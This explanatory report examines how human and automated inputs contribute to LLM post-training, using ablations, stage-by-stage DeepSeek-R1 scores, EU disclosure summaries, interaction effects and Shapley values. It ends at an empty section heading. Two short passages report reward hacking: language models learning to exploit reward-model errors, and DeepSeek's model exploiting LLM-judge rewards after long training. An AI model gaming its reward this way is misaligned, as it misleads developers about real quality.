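# Separating Human and Automated Contributions in the Post-Training of Large Language Models

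## Where people and machines enter post-training

A large language model is a program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This first stage produces the base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Post-training is all the training that follows, and developers use it to make the model follow instructions and solve tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how a base model and a post-trained model responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, stopped after naming Bush and giving the dates of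 his two terms.

Both people and machines supply the data for post-training. Human input is anything people supply, including prompts, answers, judgements, corrections, tasks, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Automated input is anything a model or program supplies, including synthetic (machine-made) prompts and answers, AI judgements, filters, and verifiers, which are programs that check an answer. Most developers mix the two and then publish a score for the finished model. Knowing how much of that score came from each would help developers decide what to pay for, and would help in judging how far AI development still depends on human work.

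### The stages

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The loss normally excludes the prompt tokens, so the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them.

Preference training comes next. It uses preference data, which are pairs of answers to one prompt with a label for the better answer. One way to use such pairs is to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, trained their reward model to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over the pairs:

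$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer that people preferred, y_l the answer they rejected and r the score. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer, which is 50% when the difference is 0 and about 73% when it is 1. Once the reward model works, reinforcement learning begins. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its SFT version, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and the language model can learn to exploit its errors.

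Nobody reads the answers during this last step. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels for it, but the reward model that scored the answers had been trained on human rankings. Those rankings are an example of inherited human input, which here means human work that reaches a model through another model or through a rule that someone derived from that work.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. The same human labels can therefore be used to train either a reward model or the language model itself.

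The newest of the common stages is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026. They describe a task as a prompt plus a grader. In a coding task, for example, the model is prompted to fix a bug and the grader runs the tests. The model makes many attempts, and the algorithm reinforces what it did in the successful ones. The model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt passes, so several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

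Developers usually go through the stages more than once. According to a 2024 count in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, Meta used five rounds of preference training for Llama 2 and six for Llama 3.1, and Nvidia used four for Nemotron. In each round, the current model writes answers that people or other models then judge. Human labels from the first round therefore shape the answers in the second, including answers that a later inventory will list as machine-written.

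### The four parts of a training example

A training example has up to four parts: a prompt, an answer, a judgement of that answer, and a selection step that decides whether the example stays in the dataset. Each part can come from a person, from a machine or from both. (An LLM judge, in the table, is a language model that compares or grades answers.)

| Part | From a person | From a model or program | From both |
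|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A user asks a chatbot a question | A model invents prompts from a few seed examples | A model rewrites a user's question |
| Answer | A contractor writes an ideal answer | A stronger model writes the answer | A model revises its draft to fit principles that people wrote |
| Judgement | An annotator picks the better of two answers | An LLM judge picks, or a program runs tests | An LLM judge grades against an expert's rubric |
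| Selection | A reviewer throws out bad examples | A filter removes duplicates | A filter removes pairs on which annotators disagree |

A single dataset can contain both human and machine work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of preference pairs published for Nvidia. Its title accurately describes the data as human-annotated, but two different models, from a pool of 17, wrote the two answers to each prompt. The prompts came from collections of real chatbot conversations. Where a conversation had several turns, models also wrote the assistant's earlier replies.

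Three to five human annotators compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and gave a reason in 10 to 50 words. They were not allowed to use language models. A fixed rule then kept the three scores that agreed most and rounded their average. For example, scores of 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3 would become 2, the rounded average of 2, 2 and 1. If even the closest three scores were more than two points apart, the pair was removed from the dataset.

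The resulting dataset has 40,476 pairs of answers. Answers average 1,695 characters, so a typical pair contains about 3,400 characters of machine-written text, along with a few numbers and short reasons from people. The dataset is mostly synthetic if you count text but entirely human if you count labels. A reward model trained on it learns which machine-written answers people prefer.

Annotators may use LLMs to produce work that is recorded as human. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it is hard to make sure contractors on training tasks are "not just using LLMs".

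### How the mix changed, 2022 to 2026

InstructGPT (2022) relied on people for nearly every judgement. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first had to write prompts because customers of the earlier GPT-3 models seldom submitted instructions. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for the SFT stage. They then ranked answers to another 33,000 prompts, four to nine at a time. Models had written those answers, so the work was already part human and part automated, but the reward signal came from the contractors' rankings.

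Models soon replaced people in parts of this work. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in late 2022, had a model make preference judgements under principles that people had written, and in 2023 the UltraFeedback dataset used GPT-4 as its annotator. Models also began to replace people in writing answers. In 2024 the newsletter Interconnects concluded, from reports by Meta, Nvidia and Apple, that preference labels were the only human data left in the standard recipe. This is too strong as a general rule, because by the newsletter's own account Apple had replaced human answers only in some domains. Tülu 3, from the same year, used about a million SFT examples, most of them synthetic, then about a million preference pairs and finally about 10,000 prompts for RLVR.

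By 2025 and 2026, part of the human work had moved towards expert tasks, rubrics and checking. Barber and Denain found that firms such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now also sell tasks and the simulated software in which a model attempts them. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. One founder said that managing experts and controlling quality was harder than finding them. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature, describes a contractor who joined several hundred people at Mercor writing sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria, which other workers then reviewed. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes coders, lawyers and bankers doing much the same work. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

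In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert concludes that machines dominate where they are more reliable than people, while people remain necessary for the hardest problems, for establishing correct answers and for steering the training. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) similarly proposes reserving scarce expert effort for the difficult cases in data annotation in general and leaving simpler labelling to models.

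In several recent recipes, the final model also learns from specialist models that the developer trains first, for instance in mathematics or coding. The final model writes its own answers and learns from the specialists' ratings of each token, a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Any human work that went into the specialists therefore reaches the final model indirectly. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4.

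### What "contribution" means

Suppose a cook makes soup with homemade stock, and tasters give it 8 out of 10. To find out how much the stock adds, the cook tries replacing it. The soup scores 4 with water, 7 with a stock cube, and 5 with water and extra vegetables. So the stock adds 4, 1, or 3 points, depending on what replaces it.

The cook has run an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component, holds the rest fixed and measures the change. What goes into the component's place is the comparator. It may be nothing, more of another input, or a cheaper version of the same thing. The contribution of a component is the change in a stated outcome when the component is present instead of a stated comparator:

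contribution = score with the component − score with the comparator

A figure for the contribution of human data therefore means little until one knows the outcome and the comparator.

Published results show the same dependence. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Neither number isolates the effect of the human data, because InstructGPT differs from GPT-3 in its demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also compared the stages in order, and found that the SFT model did better than GPT-3 with examples and that the model after reinforcement learning did better still. This comparison separates the effect of the demonstrations from that of later training, but the last step still combines the human rankings with the reinforcement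 learning algorithm.

Apple came closer to an ablation of its data. According to Interconnects, Apple slightly raised or lowered the share of one component of its SFT mixture, retrained the model and measured the change on a set of benchmarks. It repeated this for the other components and dropped those that mattered least. This method compares each component with a little more of everything else. Apple also observed that the best model after SFT did not always lead to the best model after reinforcement learning, so a contribution measured after one stage may not hold after the next.

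### Three questions about human input

People who ask how much human input matters in post-training may be asking what share of the input comes from people, how much worse the model would be without it, or what it would take to get an equally good model another way.

**How much of the data was human?** The answer depends on the unit counted. InstructGPT used about 77,000 prompts over its three stages, and about 60% of them (46,000) came with human answers or rankings. But a ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,000 ranked prompts amount to roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million human comparisons. Counting comparisons therefore gives a very different human share from counting prompts.

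Only an ablation can measure how much a score would fall without a given contribution. The contribution's share of the training examples is a poor guide. In Tülu 3, RLVR prompts made up about half a percent of the examples across the three stages, but the RLVR stage was meant to improve core skills such as mathematics. Its share of the examples does not show how much it contributed to the final mathematics score.

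Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and that of an AI label at less than one cent. At those rates, one label for each of the roughly 40,000 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference would cost between $40,000 and $400,000 from people and less than $400 from a model. These totals are illustrative, not what Nvidia paid, and using several annotators per pair would raise the human figure. If the model trained on AI labels is worse, the cost of replacing human labels also includes whatever else the developer must buy to close the gap, such as more labels, a better judge or some human checking.

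Developers' spending on human specialists is limited evidence of their value. Wang and colleagues argue that these specialists must still be valuable, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept hiring them in 2025 despite having the strongest models. The hiring suggests that the companies expected to gain from human work, but it does not show how large the gain was. A company may also pay for human labels because it has not yet tested the alternative. Few such tests exist, and according to Lambert, no study has yet focused on the balance between human and AI feedback across a broad range of domains.

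## What developers' reports reveal about each input

Without such a study, most of what outsiders know about the human and automated parts of a model's training comes from its developer. Developers usually list the kinds of data they used, and some also publish the model's scores after each stage of training. A few publish ablations that remove a single dataset, but that dataset often combines human and automated work.

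### Lists of sources

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. The summary has to cover all training from pretraining to alignment, so post-training data is in scope. How much a developer must publish depends on the input:

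| Input | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Machine-written data and AI feedback used in training | The names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market, and some information about any other models |
| Labels that the developer commissioned from people, and human data from reinforcement learning | A description in words |
| AI models that clean or enrich data | Nothing under the heading for synthetic data |
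| Quantity of data | One of three ranges for each medium, such as text or images, with all sources added together |

For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. These are far too wide to show how much post-training data a developer used. HelpSteer3-Preference, the Nvidia dataset described earlier, holds about 137 million characters of answers, or roughly 34 million tokens at four characters per token. Adding a hundred datasets of that size to 10 trillion tokens of text would increase the total by about 0.03%. The European Commission also states that developers need not disclose the exact mix of their sources.

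Mixed data does not fit the form well. In HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, the answers appear to be synthetic data and the labels are human data, so they belong in different boxes. Answers written by the model in training may not count as synthetic, because the definition covers training on the outputs of "another AI model". If they don't, the millions of attempts that a model makes during RLVR would go unlisted.

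OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates from 2 September, the day before the model reached the EU market. OpenAI says it generates synthetic data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and uses specialised internal models and third-party models where training data is scarce, for example in certain languages or tasks. For human contributions, it says that it and its vendors create data for many kinds of tasks, and that experienced professionals made data representing real knowledge work. It also trains on conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' privacy settings.

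OpenAI does not say how much synthetic data it used or how many examples the professionals made. A reader can infer that in 2026 people were still producing new data for one of the strongest models, and that OpenAI wanted this data to improve the model's help with professional tasks, but not at which stage OpenAI used the professionals' examples or whether GPT-6 Astra would be noticeably worse without them. The two inputs also overlap, since the synthetic data contains inherited human input.

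Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is vaguer. Anthropic lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its text data but does not state whether people or models supplied the preferences. It gives only the types of model that produced its synthetic data (speech-to-text, language and vision-language models) and says some were Anthropic models not on the market. It also uses chats and coding sessions from users who allow this or send feedback. Under the heading where the Commission expects commissioned human labels, Anthropic mentions only texts acquired in physical form.

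People probably labelled preference data for Opus 5. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for the model that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. This statement is about Anthropic's models in general, so it does not prove that human preference labels were used for Opus 5. Anthropic may have counted such labels among the private datasets it obtained from third parties, which its summary describes only as covering diverse domains and content types. The system card gives no proportions either. It describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

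The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave Anthropic's summary 56% for transparency, a C, and 49% for usefulness, a D+. The part on synthetic and other data scored lower, at 51% and 41%. AIAL criticised Anthropic for not naming the models that generated the synthetic data, which OpenAI did at least in part. The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not the share of its data that it disclosed. Even a perfect score would leave the mix of sources unknown, because the form does not cover it.

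The problem extends well beyond these two companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure. Their average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. Part of the drop may be because the index changed many of its indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But several developers also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

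Several of the new indicators concern these inputs. For human-generated data, Wan and colleagues ask developers for the five largest sources by volume, the instructions given to workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections. For synthetic data, they ask for the five largest sources and their purposes. These are sensible questions about working conditions and provenance, but a developer could answer all of them without revealing how much any source improved the model. Percentages do not reveal this either, such as Nvidia's statement that over 98% of the alignment data for Nemotron-4 340B was synthetic.

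### Scores after each stage

Stage-by-stage scores are more informative because they show when a model improved and at what. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full set. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasoning models built from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The *Nature* version of the paper includes scores for three intermediate models.

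The simpler of the two, R1-Zero, skipped SFT and went straight to reinforcement learning. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave points for a correct result and for the required format. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the other 15:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i is its advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, ignoring points for format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

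R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, so the program graded more than 5 million answers. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence that a model can improve greatly at mathematics without people writing solutions for it during post-training.

Training still depended on human work. The reward program needed questions with known answers, and coding tasks needed test cases. The base model had learned from a large amount of human-written mathematics and code on the web. Guo and colleagues add that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have indirectly picked up some of those models' knowledge. They conclude that the important inputs are hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation.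 Their result supports this for tasks that a program can check. For other tasks, such as writing, they still used human annotation to create training examples and kept reinforcement learning short.

R1-Zero was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built the second model, R1, in four steps:

1. SFT on a few thousand "cold-start" examples with conversational reasoning produced Dev1.
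2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for staying in one language, produced Dev2.
3. SFT on a larger mixture of reasoning and other data produced Dev3.
4. Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks, with both programs and reward models giving scores, produced R1.

At least some of the cold-start examples used in the first step contained machine reasoning that people had edited. In its original preprint of January 2025, DeepSeek lists several ways it made these examples, and one was to have annotators clean up R1-Zero's output. DeepSeek used human annotation again in the third step, for examples of tasks that a program cannot grade.

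The table gives some of the published scores, all as percentages. IF-Eval measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, an LLM judge compares the model's answers with those of another model. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, CNMO 2024 is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
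|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero and Dev1 both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, but R1-Zero received extensive reinforcement learning while Dev1 received a few thousand cold-start examples. The columns therefore don't show successive additions to one model. Dev1's AIME score is 19 points below R1-Zero's final score and 43 points above the 15.6% that R1-Zero scored at the start of its training, so the effect attributed to the cold-start data depends on which score is used as the baseline.

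Neither number measures the effect of human editing. That would have required DeepSeek to train a second Dev1 on the same machine-written reasoning before anyone edited it. The 43 points include whatever Dev1 learned from R1-Zero's reasoning, which R1-Zero developed through training on automated rewards. Guo and colleagues say Dev1 scored lower than R1-Zero because the cold-start set was small. This is plausible, but the published scores do not include a model trained on a larger set.

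The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is easier to interpret because DeepSeek continued training the same model. AIME rose by 15 points and Aider-Polyglot by 19, while the benchmarks that use LLM judges changed little or fell slightly. These changes are a fair estimate of what automated rewards added to a model already trained on the cold-start data, but not of what the same rewards would have added without it.

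According to the original preprint, DeepSeek again went back to the base model to make Dev3, training it on about 800,000 examples, many of them reasoning that Dev2 had written. Dev2 therefore contributed to Dev3 through data rather than through continued training. The Aider-Polyglot score rose from 25.6% to 44.8%. Guo and colleagues credit the non-reasoning and code-engineering data, but DeepSeek added both at once, so the scores can't be used to separate their effects.

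The last step brought the largest gains on the two benchmarks with LLM judges, about 25 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 17 on ArenaHard. Reward models helped guide this training. For the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs of answers and had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled. The preferences were automated, although some of the prompts came from users. For the safety reward model, DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines, but it does not specify whether people or models applied the labels.

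Some of the 17-point gain on ArenaHard may reflect a better fit to that benchmark's kind of judging rather than answers that people would find more helpful. DeepSeek-V3 judged answers during training using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the training reward resembled the test. DeepSeek also found that training for too long on such rewards led the model to exploit them, and it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps.

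On AIME, by contrast, the last step added only 1.7 points, about half a problem on a test of 30. Guo and colleagues explain that the model had already had most of its reasoning-specific reinforcement learning before this step. The small gain therefore does not show that reinforcement learning does little for mathematics. A stage can look unimportant simply because it comes late, which is one reason why stage-by-stage scores do not establish how much each input contributed.

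DeepSeek did test one component separately, by training with and without the reward for staying in one language. It found that the reward slightly reduced performance, but kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. Most benchmarks do not measure that preference, so an ablation scored only on those benchmarks would have counted against the reward.

### Removing one dataset

The Allen Institute for AI ran a more direct test for Tülu 3 in 2024. It retrained its 8-billion-parameter model, leaving one group of data at a time out of the SFT mixture. The institute later applied the Tülu 3 recipe to a 405-billion-parameter model, but it ran this test on the smaller one.

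| Data left out | Average of 12 scores | Largest change on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | |
| WildChat conversations | 58.9 | AlpacaEval 2.0: 12.4 to 7.5 |
| Persona data | 58.6 | IF-Eval: 72.8 to 53.6 |
| Mathematics data | 58.2 | GSM8K: 76.2 to 64.1 |
| Safety data | 58.0 | Safety: 93.1 to 74.7 |

(GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.) The averages fell by only one or two points each time, but scores on the skill that the missing data was meant to teach fell by up to 19 points. Individual benchmarks are therefore the first place to look for what a dataset contributed, because the change in an average over 12 tests depends mostly on how many of them cover that skill.

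None of these removals isolates human input. Removing WildChat comes closest, because it consists of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, but the institute removed the users' questions and ChatGPT's answers together. The five-point drop on AlpacaEval 2.0 could come from losing either. Separating the two effects would require keeping the answering model fixed and replacing the users' questions with synthetic ones, or keeping the questions and changing who answers them.

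The persona data is closer to a purely automated input. Developers prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write tasks from the viewpoint of many invented people, and models also wrote the answers. Removing this data lowered the IF-Eval score by 19 points, which shows that it greatly improved instruction following. Nothing replaced the removed examples, so the result does not show whether human-written examples of the same skill would have done as well or better.

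The same institute compared two uses of automated data in developing Olmo 3, a family of open models it released in late 2025. For the preference training of its reasoning models, it took one answer to each prompt from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the other from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. It treated the larger model's answer as the better one, so neither a person nor an LLM judge had to compare them. In tests at 7 billion parameters, DPO on these pairs improved the model, while more SFT on only the larger model's answers made it worse.

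This comparison is cleaner than the removals from Tülu 3, because the preferred answers stay the same and only the way of using them changes. The contrast between a strong and a weak answer evidently helped where copying the strong answer did not. Both versions contain the same human input, in the prompts and in whatever people had contributed to the Qwen models, so the result doesn't show whether human preference labels would have worked better. Testing that would require a third version in which people chose between the answers.

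Even developers who publish their data leave out much of the testing behind it. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) praises the openness of Tülu 3 and of SmolTalk, a dataset from the company Hugging Face, but complains that reports often omit which ablations the developers ran to set the proportions of a mixture. Without these, outsiders can reuse the mixture but cannot tell why it has a particular share of mathematics or real conversations. They also cannot tell whether a developer tried a human-written dataset and dropped it after seeing no gain.

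To compare the datasets themselves, Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models with fixed training settings. The overall score is an average over 14 benchmarks:

| Training data | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.7 | 31.1 |
| Orca | 47.7 | 32.4 |
| Tülu 3 | 50.3 | 35.2 |
| SmolTalk | 51.4 | 35.5 |

Tülu 3 contains more requests from real users, while SmolTalk relies more on model-generated conversations. SmolTalk led by one point on the larger model, but this lead cannot be attributed to the share of human prompts because the datasets differ in too many other ways. About 95% of Tülu 3's examples have a single turn, whereas 70% of SmolTalk's have several. Mathematics makes up 36% of Tülu 3 and 23% of SmolTalk, and different models wrote the answers. The overall ranking also depends partly on which benchmarks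 go into the average, since Tülu 3 was ahead on the coding tests.

Djuhera and colleagues also tested automated selection by having Llama 3.3 70B rate the prompts and answers in both datasets and keeping the best examples. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 80,000 selected examples, it generally did better than with a random 100,000 from Tülu 3, but not better overall than with 100,000 from SmolTalk. It also did clearly worse on coding and about two points worse on instruction following. The filter was meant to raise quality, but it had evidently also changed the balance of skills. For the final mixture, TuluTalk, they selected examples by task as well as rating. TuluTalk is 14% smaller than Tülu 3 and 27% smaller than SmolTalk, and matches or beats them on key benchmarks.

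This is useful evidence about automated selection because the filter could only select from existing examples. But the pool included both human-written and machine-written prompts, so the gain depended on the pool as well as the filter. The same filter might achieve more or less if the pool had no human-written prompts.

### Why developers publish so little

Competition is one reason developers withhold these details. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited both competition and safety for withholding details including the dataset's construction and the training method. Knowing how a developer combines expert work with synthetic data would help a rival, particularly if it showed which expensive inputs the rival could omit. The European Commission accepted part of this argument when it designed its form, and sought to protect trade secrets, including exactly how developers curate data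 and train their models.

Developers may also have little to gain from openness. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large companies want to avoid ranking very low in their index but have no strong incentive to rank high. IBM scored 95 out of 100, so a company can disclose far more than most do. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, and these customers may ask more about training data than chatbot users do.

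Djuhera and colleagues name the computing required as the main obstacle to systematic comparisons of post-training data. A developer that wants to test removing each of 20 datasets in turn needs 20 additional training runs, plus any repeats to check for chance variation. Djuhera and colleagues limited the computing for their own trials by using about 10% of each dataset. A large developer can do the same, or can test on a smaller model, but then has to assume that the results carry over to the model it sells.

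Finally, system cards, the best-known documents about new models, mainly report how a finished model behaves and what risks it poses. A developer can do that without explaining how much each training input helped. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a safety overview and covers data and training in only a few paragraphs. It mentions diverse datasets, a filter that reduces personal information, and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, but it gives no quantities of human or synthetic data.

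A missing figure is therefore weak evidence about what the developer knows. Apple ran such tests on its SFT mixture, as described earlier. Other companies that pay for expert work have a financial motive to run similar tests, whether or not they publish the results.

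## Why an overall gain cannot be divided afterwards

When a developer keeps such tests private, outsiders cannot work out the value of human input from the scores it does publish. Suppose a report gives scores for the base model and the finished model. To tell whether the developer could have managed without the human input, outsiders would also need the score of a model trained with the automated input alone, which cannot be calculated from the other two.

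### The missing scores

Let Y(h,a) be a model's score on some test, where h is 1 if the model received the human input and 0 if it received the comparator instead. The variable a is defined the same way for the automated input. In the two invented cases below, the comparator is nothing, so 0 means that the input was left out.

| Model | Score | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input | Y(0,0) | 50 | 50 |
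| Human input only | Y(1,0) | 58 | 50 |
| Automated input only | Y(0,1) | 62 | 52 |
| Both inputs | Y(1,1) | 64 | 64 |

A developer's report contains at most the top and bottom rows, which are identical in the two cases. The middle rows show how much the human input matters. A developer that dropped the human input would lose 2 points in case A (64 − 62) and 12 points in case B (64 − 52).

In case A, the two inputs largely teach the same thing. They might be human-written and machine-written solutions to the same kind of mathematics problem. In case B, each input needs the other. Experts might write rubrics, and a model might grade answers against them. The rubrics have no effect on training until something applies them, and the grader is of little use without good criteria.

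If neither input ever lowers the score, a reader who knows only the 50 and the 64 can conclude only that dropping the human input would lower the score by somewhere between 0 and 14 points. That assumption does not always hold, since DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language slightly lowered benchmark performance.

The difference between the two cases is their interaction, the amount by which the joint effect of two inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects:

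$$I = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

In case A, the separate gains are 8 and 12 points, which add up to 20, but the joint gain is 14, so the interaction is −6. In case B, the separate gains are 0 and 2 points and the joint gain is also 14, so the interaction is +12. The joint gain can be divided into the two separate gains only when the interaction is zero, because each input then adds the same number of points whether or not the other is present.

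The size of an interaction, and even its sign, can depend on the scale, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains for medical research. Suppose each input alone raises a score from 50 to 60, and both together raise it to 71. In points, the interaction is +1, because two separate gains of 10 would have given 70. In ratios, the interaction is negative, because two successive rises of 20% would have given 72. Epidemiologists face this problem when two exposures affect the same disease. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guide for such studies, describes a layout that shows the separate and joint effects side by side, so that readers can calculate the interaction on either scale. The equivalent for post-training would be to publish the scores with neither input, with each alone, and with both.

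### Sharing the credit

Even with all four scores, there is more than one way to say how much the human input contributed. A popular way of dividing a joint gain is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. It is the average gain from adding a component, taken over every order in which one could add the components. With two inputs there are only two orders, so the Shapley value of the human input is:

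$$\phi_h = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)\big]$$

In case A, the human input adds 8 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 5. The automated input adds 12 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, an average of 9. In case B, the human input adds 0 or 12, an average of 6, and the automated input adds 2 or 14, an average of 8.

The Shapley value divides a gain so that the shares always add up to the total, two inputs with identical effects get equal shares, and an input that never changes the score gets nothing. If a developer adds the scores of two tests together, each input's share of the combined gain is the sum of its shares on the two tests. No other rule has all of these properties. Researchers have begun to apply the Shapley value to post-training. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference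 Optimization* (2025) treats preference datasets as the contributors and measures the behaviour of models aligned on different combinations of them.

But the Shapley value is a poor guide to which inputs a developer can drop. The human share is 5 points in case A and 6 in case B, yet dropping the human input loses 2 points in case A and 12 in case B. The human share equals what the input adds on its own plus half the interaction (8 − 3 = 5 in case A, 0 + 6 = 6 in case B), whereas the loss includes the whole interaction (8 − 6 = 2 in case A, 0 + 12 = 12 in case B).

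| Question | Calculation | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would it cost to drop the human input now? | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 2 | 12 |
| What would the human input achieve without the automated input? | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 8 | 0 |
| How far does the effect of one input depend on the other? | Interaction | −6 | +12 |
| How could one share the credit fairly? | Shapley value, human / automated | 5 / 9 | 6 / 8 |

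A developer deciding whether to renew a contract with human experts needs the first row. If the contract costs $1 million, each point that would be lost without it costs $500,000 in case A and about $83,000 in case B. Dividing by the Shapley values instead would give $200,000 and about $167,000, which would make the two contracts look almost equally worthwhile. The Shapley value suits other purposes, such as dividing a bonus between two teams that have already done the work.

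### Four scores from a real recipe

*HelpSteer2* (2024), a paper on the predecessor of Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, contains enough scores for a similar calculation. The human input is 10,000 human-labelled preference pairs, which were used to train a reward model. The automated input is Daring Anteater, a set of mostly machine-written SFT answers. Its comparator is Open Assistant, a set written by volunteers and other members of the public. The scores come from MT-Bench, in which an LLM judge grades conversations out of 10.

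| SFT data | Without the reward model | With the reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant (crowd-sourced) | 6.75 | 7.44 | 0.69 |
| Daring Anteater (mostly machine-written) | 7.96 | 8.28 | 0.32 |

The total improvement is 1.53 points, from 6.75 to 8.28. The reward model accounts for 45% of it when added first and 21% when added last. The interaction is −0.37, so this recipe resembles case A more than case B. According to *HelpSteer2*, this is because the machine-written answers were mostly good already, while the crowd-sourced ones varied widely in quality and left more for the reward model to improve.

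Part of the interaction may come from the scale, since a model that starts at 7.96 has less room to rise. As a share of the remaining distance to 10, the reward model's gains were 21% and 16%, a smaller difference but in the same direction. The two SFT datasets may also differ in topics, length and size, as well as in who wrote the answers. The table therefore shows that the reward model's value depended on the SFT data, but it does not prove that machine authorship was the reason.

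### Why the share of the data is no substitute

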